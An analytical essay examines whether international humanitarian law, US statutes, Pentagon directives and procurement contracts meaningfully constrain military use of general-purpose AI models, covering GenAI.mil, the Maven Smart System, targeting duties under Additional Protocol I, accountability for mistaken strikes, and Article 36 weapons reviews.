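# Whether existing military law and policy can constrain general-purpose AI

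## General-purpose AI in the armed forces and the rules said to govern it

General-purpose AI is software, most often a large language model, that can do many kinds of task, so its users decide what to use it for after it is built. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Armed forces used narrower AI for decades before these models. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US military of the 1990s planned the movement of people and supplies with a program made for that job, and how its best-known AI project of 2017 was built to recognise objects in battlefield data. The US Department of Defense now offers commercial language models to a workforce of about three million, and its forces have used one of them to look for targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

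The department's leaders say existing law already governs its use of general-purpose AI. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, described the process in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*. Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and the department complies. He argued that a company that adds its own restrictions is making policy that belongs to elected officials. He was referring to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which was then refusing to drop two limits on military use of its model.

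Others doubt that the existing rules do much. Lyngaas found that the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may enter the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Anthropic argued in its lawsuit against the government that the law has not kept pace with the technology. Tech Policy Press' *The Problem with AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight* accepts that new regulation is urgent but rejects the idea of a legal void: "A war crime committed using AI is still a war crime." These positions conflict less than they seem to. A rule can cover conduct while giving almost no guidance on it, and an office restrained by a clear rule may be free to rewrite that rule.

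### How a general-purpose model differs from a purpose-built system

The makers of a purpose-built system design it, test it and seek approval for it with one stated military job in mind. The image-recognition software of 2017 was built this way, so an evaluator could show it footage with known contents and count the mistakes. A general-purpose model has no such fixed function. The same copy of Claude can tidy up a job description and pick out suspected missile sites from intelligence reports. Legal checks on weapons begin with what the thing is for, so lawyers lose their usual starting point. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on weapons controls for AI, argues that neither a model's architecture nor its training compute makes it a weapon, but that people can turn it into one by the way they develop, modify or deploy it. If that is right, a headquarters could change a model's legal character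 without buying anything, simply by giving it a new task.

The model's behavior also depends on the prompt, the documents it is given and the software its operators have connected to it. With no connections, it can only return text. Once it has access to a map, a database of sensor reports and a program for assigning aircraft, its text can set off actions in all of them. Evaluators may test one such arrangement, and users may build another the next day. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task of several steps, usually by operating other software. In April 2026 a defense official, Jacob Glassman, said that personnel had created 100,000 agents in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Most of these presumably do office chores, but each has its own combination of instructions and tools, and it is hard to see how any test office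 could examine them one by one.

The military also wants to replace its models quickly. The Department of War (2026), still legally the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in January. In it, Hegseth ordered his staff to arrange for the newest models to reach the force within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend. A legal or technical review of one version may not hold for the next, and a 30-day cycle leaves little time to repeat it. Deployment has been slower in practice, at least for new suppliers. OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT was coming to the military's platform, and Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that it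 arrived at the end of August, after months of security testing.

Finally, the people who shape the model's behaviour are outside the chain of command. Mishra and colleagues describe national security as increasingly dependent on the ethical standards and business decisions of a few technology firms. A commander can discipline a subordinate who fails to follow instructions, but has no such authority over the engineers at Google who trained Gemini. The military's relationship with a supplier can also end abruptly. In March 2026 a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that his service would not use Claude in its targeting software because of the department's dispute with Anthropic. The software stayed in service, but a user who had learned where the old model tended to go wrong would have had to learn this afresh for any successor.

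### The military uses

GenAI.mil, one of two American platforms that come up throughout the debate, is a website that gives the department's personnel access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT in August 2026. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reported 1.7 million users in September, of whom about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day. At that point it ran on a network for controlled unclassified information. The department plans to put similar models on its secret and top-secret networks, which would bring them much closer to operational decisions.

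The Maven Smart System has gone further in the same direction. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built it to combine intelligence and sensor data for commanders and to speed up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, twice as many as in January. Maven also shows that the two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart. It grew out of the object-recognition project of 2017. By March 2026 it had integrated Claude, according to Bloomberg (2026), and by September it also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, told Croxton in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Anyone who approved Maven for finding objects in video approved a much smaller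 system than the one now called Maven.

Drafting is the most ordinary use. Glassman described a short-handed team that owed Congress a report and wrote it with GenAI.mil in about a week. The team told him the report was their best in five years. He did not identify it, so no outsider can judge its quality. The example matters because legislators rely on such reports to supervise the department, and an error stated with confidence in one would weaken that supervision.

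US forces had taken chatbot-style tools on deployment for intelligence work by the spring of 2025, according to *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An analyst who reads a model's summary instead of the underlying reports does not see what the model left out. Recommending targets goes a step further. Lyngaas reported that in the Iran war, Claude and similar tools sifted satellite and signals data and flagged possible targets for commanders. In military policy this is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes.

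The best-documented work in cyber operations is defensive. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions a collaboration with DARPA, the department's research agency, to help people who defend computer networks. Agents that act through other software are the newest use and potentially the widest. Hegseth's strategy includes Agent Network, a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Other countries are experimenting too. Mishra and colleagues cite researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China who used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations without human help.

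This list leaves out a much-discussed use, autonomous weapon systems, which US policy defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The department is not publicly known to run Claude or any other leading commercial model inside one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the department's policy on such weapons, worries less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. So general-purpose models may, for now, matter least in the weapons with the most detailed AI policy.

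### Who makes the rules and who can change them

The oldest set of rules is the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), the treaties and customary law on how wars may be fought. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians.

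No government can change these rules alone, but each can decide how to interpret them. The United States gives its interpretation in the Law of War Manual, which the Department of Defense revised in July 2023 and intends to keep revising. Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from a law-of-war centre at West Point, notes that the meaning of "feasible" has shifted as armies gained new ways to gather and combine information. Better software could therefore raise the legal standard commanders must meet. Specialists are still working out such questions, and the same institute's project for a manual on AI in warfare will probably run into 2027. Enforcement falls first to a state's own military justice system, then in some cases to foreign or international courts. Mishra and colleagues found no global agreement on military AI, only several overlapping, non-binding frameworks.

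Statutes come next. Congress passes and amends them, courts can apply them, and Congress can withhold money or demand information when it is dissatisfied. It usually legislates on defense through the yearly defense authorization act. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes provisions that both armed services committees wrote for fiscal year 2026 on AI governance and on teams to assess models. Some of those provisions direct the department to adopt commercial AI, so the same bills promote both adoption and oversight.

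The department's own directives and guidance rank below statute. They include Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems and the principles the department calls Responsible AI. The secretary can rewrite them, and the president can order him to. President Trump did this in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required an annual review. Hegseth's January strategy had already created a "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements that do not come from statute, which on its face includes directives. This matters for Michael's argument because his list of rules that already govern the military included the department's long-standing regulations on autonomous weapons alongside acts of Congress. The department must obey both, but it can rewrite only the regulations.

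Contracts are the last layer. A supplier can write limits into its terms, and can go to court or withdraw its product if the customer breaks them. Hegseth's strategy aims to remove that possibility by putting an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so that the military may use the model for any purpose the law permits. The June memorandum went further and ordered the termination of contracts with companies that wish to limit government use, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). An "any lawful use" clause has almost no content of its own, so it restrains the military only as much as the other layers do.

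### Four questions inside one

To ask whether existing rules can constrain general-purpose AI is to ask four things at once:

1. Does the rule apply to this use of the model?
2. Is it specific enough to tell someone what to do or not do?
3. Does it bind, or can the people under it waive or rewrite it?
4. Does anyone enforce it?

A rule must pass all four tests to constrain much, and different rules fail different tests. Suppose an intelligence officer asks a language model inside Maven to rank buildings by the likelihood that they hold weapons, and a commander orders a strike on the top-ranked one. The duty of precautions applies, since it covers attacks whatever tools the attacker used. The department agrees, and an official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. The duty is also binding, and no waiver board in Washington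 can release the United States from it. But it is weak on specificity, because the word "feasible" sets no minimum time for checking the ranking and no error rate above which the commander must ignore it.

Enforcement in this case would depend on whether investigators could reconstruct what the commander saw. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. That question would be hard to answer if nobody kept the prompt, or if a newer model had since replaced the one that produced the list.

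Directive 3000.09 may not even apply to this example, because it covers weapon systems, and here a person chooses the target and the software never fires anything. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would fall under the directive's definitions. Where the directive does apply, its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting. That reasoning has some merit, since a fixed rule suited to missile defence, where an operator may have seconds, would be a poor rule for a planned strike on a building. But the vagueness also leaves much of the decision about what level is appropriate to the people the directive is meant to restrain.

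Enforcement also needs someone to hold responsible. Bloomberg reported that the March 2026 memo making Maven a permanent program promised "clear lines of accountability" for its performance. That autumn the office in charge of Maven, the Chief Digital and AI Office, was renamed the Super Intelligence Office under a presidential order that changed terminology but not existing regulations. The office then removed most of its leaders from its public website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that department spokespeople would not confirm who was directing the Maven program. The department's own staff may well know who answers for Maven, but a legislator or reporter with a question about a strike would not know whom to ask.

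## What the law of armed conflict demands of a commander who uses a general-purpose model

The rules on attack took their present form in 1977, mostly in Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. They place duties on people, so the commander who acts on a language model's output can obey or break them, but the model cannot. The encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Both are bound instead by customary law, meaning rules that grow out of what states do in the belief that the law obliges them. Custom and treaty impose nearly the same main duties, but some of the differences matter to a commander who has a list of targets from a model.

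### What each article requires

Most of the targeting duties in *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 1977) apply to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary", in offence or defence. An analyst who asks Claude to condense intercepted messages is not carrying out an attack in this sense. But Article 57 also imposes a wider duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. In *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, Liivoja (2025) argues that this duty requires armed forces to assess any use of technology that could kill or injure civilians. If so, the duty applies as soon as a headquarters lets a model summarise intelligence for its targeting staff.

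Article 48 of Additional Protocol I contains the basic rule of distinction between civilian and military targets. Yordanova notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, treats this as a rule from which no state may depart. It also binds the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the treaty. A model's label does not change a building's status under the rule. If a model labels a bakery a weapons store, the legal question is whether the commander had good enough grounds to believe it was one.

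Article 50 counts as a civilian anyone outside the armed forces and certain similar groups, and attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Language models are good at finding connections, for example that a man phoned a certain number, drove to a certain warehouse and shares a surname with a known fighter. None of this amounts to direct participation, and a summary of what he did in March does not show what he is doing in June. The analyst would have to ask for specific acts and dates, then look them up in the original reports.

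Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. If a model draws a single outline around a district where it has found five suspected depots, it is unlawful to bomb the whole area as one target. The same article contains the rule of proportionality, under which a commander must weigh expected civilian harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can help with part of this, and some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, according to the ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. But lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on a plan the model may not have seen. A language model will readily write a persuasive paragraph concluding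 that a strike is proportionate, but a commander who merely signs it has not made the judgement the law requires.

Under Article 52, a building or other object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage (Schmitt, 2026, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*). The advantage is judged in "the circumstances ruling at the time", so a warehouse that held rockets last week may fail the test today if the rockets have gone. The United States reads the first condition more broadly than most states do, and includes objects that help an enemy sustain its war effort. The instruction to "find military objectives" therefore means different things in different armies, and somebody has to decide which meaning goes into the prompt.

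When there is doubt whether a house, school or place of worship serves a military purpose, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it does not. Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no such presumption. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. They must evaluate that information in good faith and may not attack on "mere speculation". Michael Meier, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, welcomed the change in a Lieber Institute commentary and added that no serious commentator thinks the slightest doubt bars an attack. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (Voss, 2023) was more critical and found that the changes created confusion about implementation.

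If a model flags a house as a command post, the better reading of the American wording is that a commander cannot evaluate the flag in good faith without some idea of how often such flags are wrong. The manual supports this reading because, as another Lieber Institute commentary points out, decisions made in good faith must also be consistent with the duty to take feasible precautions to verify the target. Read carelessly, the manual would let the flag defeat the presumption that is supposed to protect the house from the model's mistakes, since the flag is itself information available at the time and indicates a military objective.

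That duty comes from Article 57, which applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. A model's ranking of buildings by how likely they are to hold weapons does not account for danger to civilians, so a commander who starts at the top of the list may break this last rule. The United States has denied that the rule is part of customary law.

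States have interpreted "feasible" as depending on the situation. Algeria's declaration on joining Additional Protocol I (available in WIPO's legal database) ties the word to the circumstances, information and means available at the time. When the Department of Defense announced the 2023 revision of its Law of War Manual, it assured commanders that they could still act at "the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. That latitude is harder to justify for a planned strike when the model has just saved the staff two days of reading. If the staff can now read the original reports in twenty minutes, doing so is feasible, and the time saved is a reason to verify more.

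Suppose a model condenses those reports into a page and leaves out a line about families sheltering in the basement. Nothing on the page would make the civilian presence "apparent" to the commander. The ICRC holds that the person deciding must consider all the information reasonably available, including the AI output, or else becomes a "human rubber stamp". A report one click away is reasonably available, so the commander seems required to open the reports on which the identification of the target and the estimate of civilian presence depend. The commander need not read everything the model read, since that would make the summary pointless.

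### A worked example: screening a thousand buildings

Imagine that a headquarters asks a model to screen 1,000 buildings, of which 20 are military. The model has 95% sensitivity, so it flags 95% of the military buildings, and 95% specificity, so it correctly passes over 95% of the civilian ones. It flags 19 of the 20 military buildings. It also flags 5% of the 980 civilian buildings, which is 49. The commander receives a list of 68 buildings, of which 19 are military, or 28%. In symbols, with *p* as the share of buildings that are military, the chance that a flagged building is military is:

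sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)] = 0.019 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 0.28

Most people who hear "95% accurate" expect about one flag in twenty to be wrong. Here almost three in four are wrong, because civilian buildings are so much more numerous. The result changes a great deal with the setting:

| Setting | Military buildings flagged | Civilian buildings flagged | Share of flags that are military |
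|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military buildings in 1,000, one screening | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| The same, with specificity of 99.8% | 19 | 2 | 91% |
| 200 military buildings in 1,000, one screening | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 in 1,000, with a second, independent check of the same accuracy | 18 | 2 or 3 | 88% |

Under the rules on doubt, the commander may not treat the 68 flagged buildings as targets. A flagged house is still more likely to be civilian than military, so the treaty's presumption protects it. The American version should lead to the same result if the commander knows the figures. A flag raises the chance that a building is military from 2% to 28%, which is a good reason to send a drone for a closer look but not to bomb the building.

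A second check would remove most of the errors, but only if it is independent. An analyst who reads the model's explanation and finds it convincing adds little. Another model may repeat the mistake if both misread the same kind of roof. A useful check would draw on a different kind of evidence, such as a human source or several days of observation. Even then, two or three civilian buildings would probably remain among about twenty, and the law sets no numerical limit on errors. Whether the result is good enough depends on what further checks are feasible, how long the opportunity will last and what is at stake, so two careful officers could disagree without either misreading Article 57.

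The articles also apply to each attack separately. They require the planners of a strike to do what is feasible, but contain no separate test for a targeting process that will hit dozens of civilian buildings over a campaign. A lawyer could argue that the duty of constant care covers the process, but that duty is worded very generally.

A real headquarters would rarely know the numbers in the table. It would have to estimate how many of the buildings were military, which is partly what it wanted the model to find out. The model's error rates would also be uncertain, and they can worsen during a war. The ICRC warns that adversaries adapt and deceive, so data from before the fighting may soon stop being representative. If a model scored 95% on a test in one city in peacetime, a commander could not infer much about how it would perform in another city in the third month of a siege.

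### Who answers for a mistaken strike

The state is, in principle, the easiest party to hold responsible. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025) gives two requirements, neither of which is a guilty mind: a breach of an international obligation, and a legal basis for attributing the wrongful act to the state. Soldiers act for their state whatever software they use, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its supplier's model. Claimants still need a court with jurisdiction over that government, and they have to show what the attackers failed to do, largely from records that the attackers hold.

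Criminal liability is harder to establish because war crimes require intent or something close to it. Yang cites International Criminal Court judgments for *dolus directus* of the second degree, under which the accused need not have wanted the result but must have known it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A 1998 judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia supports a lower standard, *dolus eventualis*, which requires only that the accused foresaw the result as a real possibility and accepted it. Yang was writing about autonomous weapons, where the machine's choices can obscure what anyone knew. With a decision-support system, a person chose the target and investigators can ask why, but it is still difficult to prove what that person knew.

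Suppose a commander who believes that a flag is 95% reliable strikes one of the 68 buildings and kills a family. The belief was wrong and perhaps careless, but carelessness meets neither standard. Suppose another commander knows that about 49 of the 68 buildings are civilian and orders strikes on all 68. A prosecutor could argue that this commander knew the strikes would hit civilian buildings, since that was practically certain. The two cases differ mainly in what the commander knew about the model. An armed force that never measures its models' errors, or never passes the results on, therefore makes its officers harder to convict.

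Command responsibility only partly closes this gap. Under Article 86 of the protocol, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have concluded it was happening, and did not take feasible steps to stop it. That could apply to a general who learns that a targeting cell approves flags without reading them and lets it continue. But the rule requires a breach by a subordinate, and a model is not legally a subordinate. If everyone below the general made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for which the general is responsible.

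An operator who writes the prompt and moves the result into a target file may well be among those who "plan" an attack under Article 57. National military law can punish such a person without proof of a war crime. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty, so an officer who skipped a required check could face a court-martial even if they meant no harm. But someone must first have required the check, and Article 57 does not itself specify one.

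Developers are usually the furthest from the strike. Individuals at a company can commit war crimes or assist in them, but the people who trained a model for millions of customers had no particular attack in mind. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), expects suppliers to become more closely involved, because many AI products will need monitoring, updates and refinement during use and some armed forces lack the expertise to manage them alone. An engineer who adjusts a targeting prompt during a campaign knows much more about its purpose than one who trained the underlying model. The engineer might also be taking a direct part in hostilities, and so lose a civilian's protection from attack. Company buildings are also at risk. SIPRI reports that Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and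 the United Arab Emirates in 2026, although they provided a wide range of civilian services. As with any strike, the lawfulness of such an attack depends on Article 52 and on proportionality.

### What this law does not reach

The duties on attack apply only in armed conflict. Yordanova gives the usual definition, from the Yugoslavia tribunal: a resort to armed force between states, or protracted armed violence involving organised armed groups. If a defense agency has a model compile profiles of people at home from their phone and purchase records, no article discussed here restricts it, so the limits have to come from the constitution, surveillance statutes and human rights law. The articles also don't cover using a model to sort job applications or draft a report to Congress, which is probably the kind of work most GenAI.mil users do. A general promise that the military's AI will comply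 with the law of armed conflict therefore doesn't constrain most of its AI use.

It is also unclear how far the law of armed conflict covers some wartime uses. Models can help break into computer networks or produce propaganda, often without any "act of violence". The ICRC asks states to consider whether existing law gives enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber tools. Human rights law might fill part of the gap, but governments dispute how far it applies in war. India (2025), explaining its votes on a UN resolution about military AI, said it accepts no obligations under human rights law in armed conflict.

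That resolution followed an earlier one, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (resolution 79/239, 2024), which is the nearest thing to a worldwide statement on the subject. It was the UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, and it passed by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. It affirms that international law "applies to matters governed by it" at every stage of an AI system's life cycle, from before design to decommissioning. This breadth is useful because it means legal questions arise before anyone fires a weapon. But the quoted phrase is circular, since it means only that the law applies where it applies, and it leaves open which duties fall on a designer or a buyer.

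The resolution fits general-purpose AI especially badly, since it excludes AI in the civilian domain. Google built Gemini for the public before the Pentagon adopted it, and the resolution does not settle whether the model's training was part of the military life cycle or whether that life cycle began with the contract. The resolution also creates no new duty for armed forces. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and in this one the Assembly asks states only to address, assess and discuss the subject and to share knowledge voluntarily with developing countries.

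*First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records that the United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against its successor in 2025. The Assembly adopted the successor by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. In their *Explanation of vote*, US diplomats rejected any UN effort "to assert control over AI" and called their country the "gold standard" for its use. They did not deny that the law of armed conflict applies to military AI, but they disputed who should develop the rules further.

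### Whether the existing duties are enough

The United States is the most prominent supporter of the view that existing rules are sufficient. Its manual applies the ordinary duties of good faith and verification to every attack, with no special regime for AI. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) predicts that AI will reduce unintentional harm by giving commanders a better picture of events. Khachatryan, an international lawyer outside government, comes fairly close to this position in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*. He thinks the principles remain in force and now need to be built into software, records and military routine. Liivoja supports the narrower claim that existing law already requires an assessment of a technology's effects, but regards compliance with the law as only one part of responsible use.

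The ICRC agrees that existing law is the starting point but thinks it needs additions. For autonomous weapons, it wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable systems and those that target people. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that governments meeting in November 2026 agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to rein in such weapons. For decision-support systems, where general-purpose models now matter most, the ICRC offers only preliminary recommendations and leaves open whether states should adopt them as law, operational guidance or policy. Others stress the weaknesses of the present rules. Yordanova says the law has repeatedly lagged behind new weapons, and Yang thinks the difficulty of proving intent could defeat the principle that accountability must stay with people.

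The screening example gives some support to each side. The existing duties settle the worst case without a new treaty, since nobody who understands the figures may bomb all 68 buildings. But they are vague about how much checking a commander must do. A numerical threshold would not help much. To apply a rule that 95% of targets must be military, a headquarters would need error rates and base rates that it seldom has, and officers under pressure could choose whichever estimate met the threshold.

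Procedural rules look more promising because an inspector can check compliance. The ICRC recommends that armed forces use these systems only for tasks on which they have rigorously tested them, that developers record the limits of the testing and share them with users, and that they test again whenever the intended use or function changes. In the example, a commander would then at least know about the 49 false flags. Testing would cause delay and could be very expensive for a model with thousands of possible tasks. The delay and expense seem reasonable for choosing targets but not for office work, so any such rule would have to distinguish between uses.

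The duties are hard to enforce, but this is a weaker reason for a treaty, because the same governments would investigate themselves under the new rules and the same courts would lack jurisdiction over them. New obligations could still improve the evidence. Khachatryan calls for tamper-resistant records of inputs and decisions, and for logs that link each stage of a system's life to named people. Articles 48 to 57 do not require such records, or even a copy of the prompt.

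The American prediction that AI will spare civilians may be right. The ICRC suggests tools that would warn forces of civilians nearby or recognise protective emblems, but its *Frequently asked questions* finds that new military technologies often increase the risks. Neither outcome would settle whether the law is adequate. A more accurate model could reduce the harm from each strike but lead commanders to order many more strikes and check each one less, partly because of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. The weapons review under Article 36 is the law's main opportunity to catch such a problem before an attack, if that article covers general-purpose models at all.

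## Whether a general-purpose model must pass a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would, "in some or all circumstances", break any international rule that binds it. The duty begins when the state first studies such an item and lasts until its forces adopt it, so it applies in peacetime as well as in war. When governments negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, some proposed an international body to assess new weapons. The proposal won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), so each state reviews its own.

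### What a reviewer does

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) sets out the usual steps of a review. The reviewer first decides whether the item falls under Article 36, then looks for a rule that specifically bans or restricts it. If there is none, the reviewer applies general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The reviewer considers the item's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, and can approve it with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to the conditions in which it works well.

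Each state chooses who conducts its weapons reviews. Some have standing committees, but a single defence official or a commander with a legal adviser may also conduct a review. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review, whatever the manufacturer or another government has concluded, so an assurance from Google or OpenAI would not be enough. Article 36 (2016), a disarmament organisation named after the provision, points out that no state has to show its review to anyone else. Governments usually keep their reviews secret.

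Buchan reports that fewer than 20 states are known to review new weapons, although the protocol that requires these reviews has 175 parties. The figure comes from a 2019 article, and the true number may be higher because a state need not announce its procedure. Older evidence suggests a similar range. The UK government (2016) reported that fourteen states had compared their practice at a forum the year before, and SIPRI (2017) warned that the scarcity of formal procedures could undermine the control of future military technology.

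The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. The Pentagon's Directive 5000.01 requires a legal review when the department intends to acquire a weapon or weapon system, and an Army regulation also covers development and fielding, according to the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, says in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* that legal reviews are part of every use case and continue throughout a weapon system's life. But the written requirement is narrower than Article 36. Buchan notes that it covers weapons and weapon systems but not other means or methods of warfare. Lawyers may well examine other software too, but the policy does not require them to, and the department can rewrite it.

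*Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) finds a wider legal basis for reviews in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has ratified. In that article, states promise to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state breaks this promise by fielding military AI without assessing whether its forces can use it lawfully. The promise is not limited to weapons, means or methods, and it continues to apply after first use. Buchan agrees that the promise requires a check before fielding, but denies that it duplicates Article 36, which applies as soon as a state starts studying a weapon and requires the state to check the weapon against all of international law. Neither the United States nor Israel has accepted that treaty or customary law requires it to conduct reviews.

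### Four uses of a model

Article 36 does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Lawyers generally treat a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks, and many states include the whole system around it. In the definition Buchan uses, a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it. A method is a general way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing.

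An office assistant that drafts job descriptions on GenAI.mil is none of these things and needs no review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) advises states to review civilian software when they acquire it for use in conflict. But if an intelligence officer pastes intercepted messages into the office assistant and asks it to suggest targets, a lawyer won't learn of the new use through the procurement process.

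A model that ranks targets is the hardest case. Buchan classes Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that suggest people and buildings to attack, as means of warfare, even though officers make the final decision. By that reasoning, Claude became a means of warfare when it started flagging targets inside Maven. American policy probably leads to a different answer, because a ranking tool would have to be part of a weapon system to need review. A 1979 Army regulation limited that term to components that directly cause injury or damage. The Netherlands and Switzerland go further and would consider a targeting sensor when they review the missile system it belongs to. But a model on a headquarters server may supply targets to aircraft, artillery and drones without being part of any of them.

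A **model inside an armed drone** is the easiest to classify if it helps select or engage targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) finds that Article 36 clearly covers autonomous weapons. American policy also requires a legal review, and Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review for some of these weapons. The reviewer would assess the drone with the model installed, so the approval would not cover the same model in a drone with different sensors. A model that only plans the drone's route is harder to classify, since Buchan does not count navigation aids as means of warfare.

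Whether an **agent used in cyber attack** needs a review depends on what it does to the enemy's computers. A post published by the ICRC (2022) leaves passive espionage outside Article 36 but includes technology that turns information gathering into disruption. States disagree about how much disruption counts as an attack. Some include deleting data, whereas most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law of cyber operations, counted a loss of function as damage only if the repair requires new physical parts. The Pentagon's manual requires reviews of cyber weapons but does not treat every cyber capability as a weapon. An agent with access to an enemy network can copy files on one instruction and erase them on the next. If its operators expect to use it for both, the reviewer should treat it as a weapon from the start.

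### Whether decision-support systems belong in the review

The main argument for reviewing target-ranking tools is that they influence who gets attacked. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can lead an operator to approve targets passively, so that a decision-support system works in practice as an autonomous weapon. A state should not be able to avoid a review by adding a person who only approves the system's output. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC would count such systems as means of warfare when they are built into weapon platforms, and as methods of warfare when they influence how forces use weapons.

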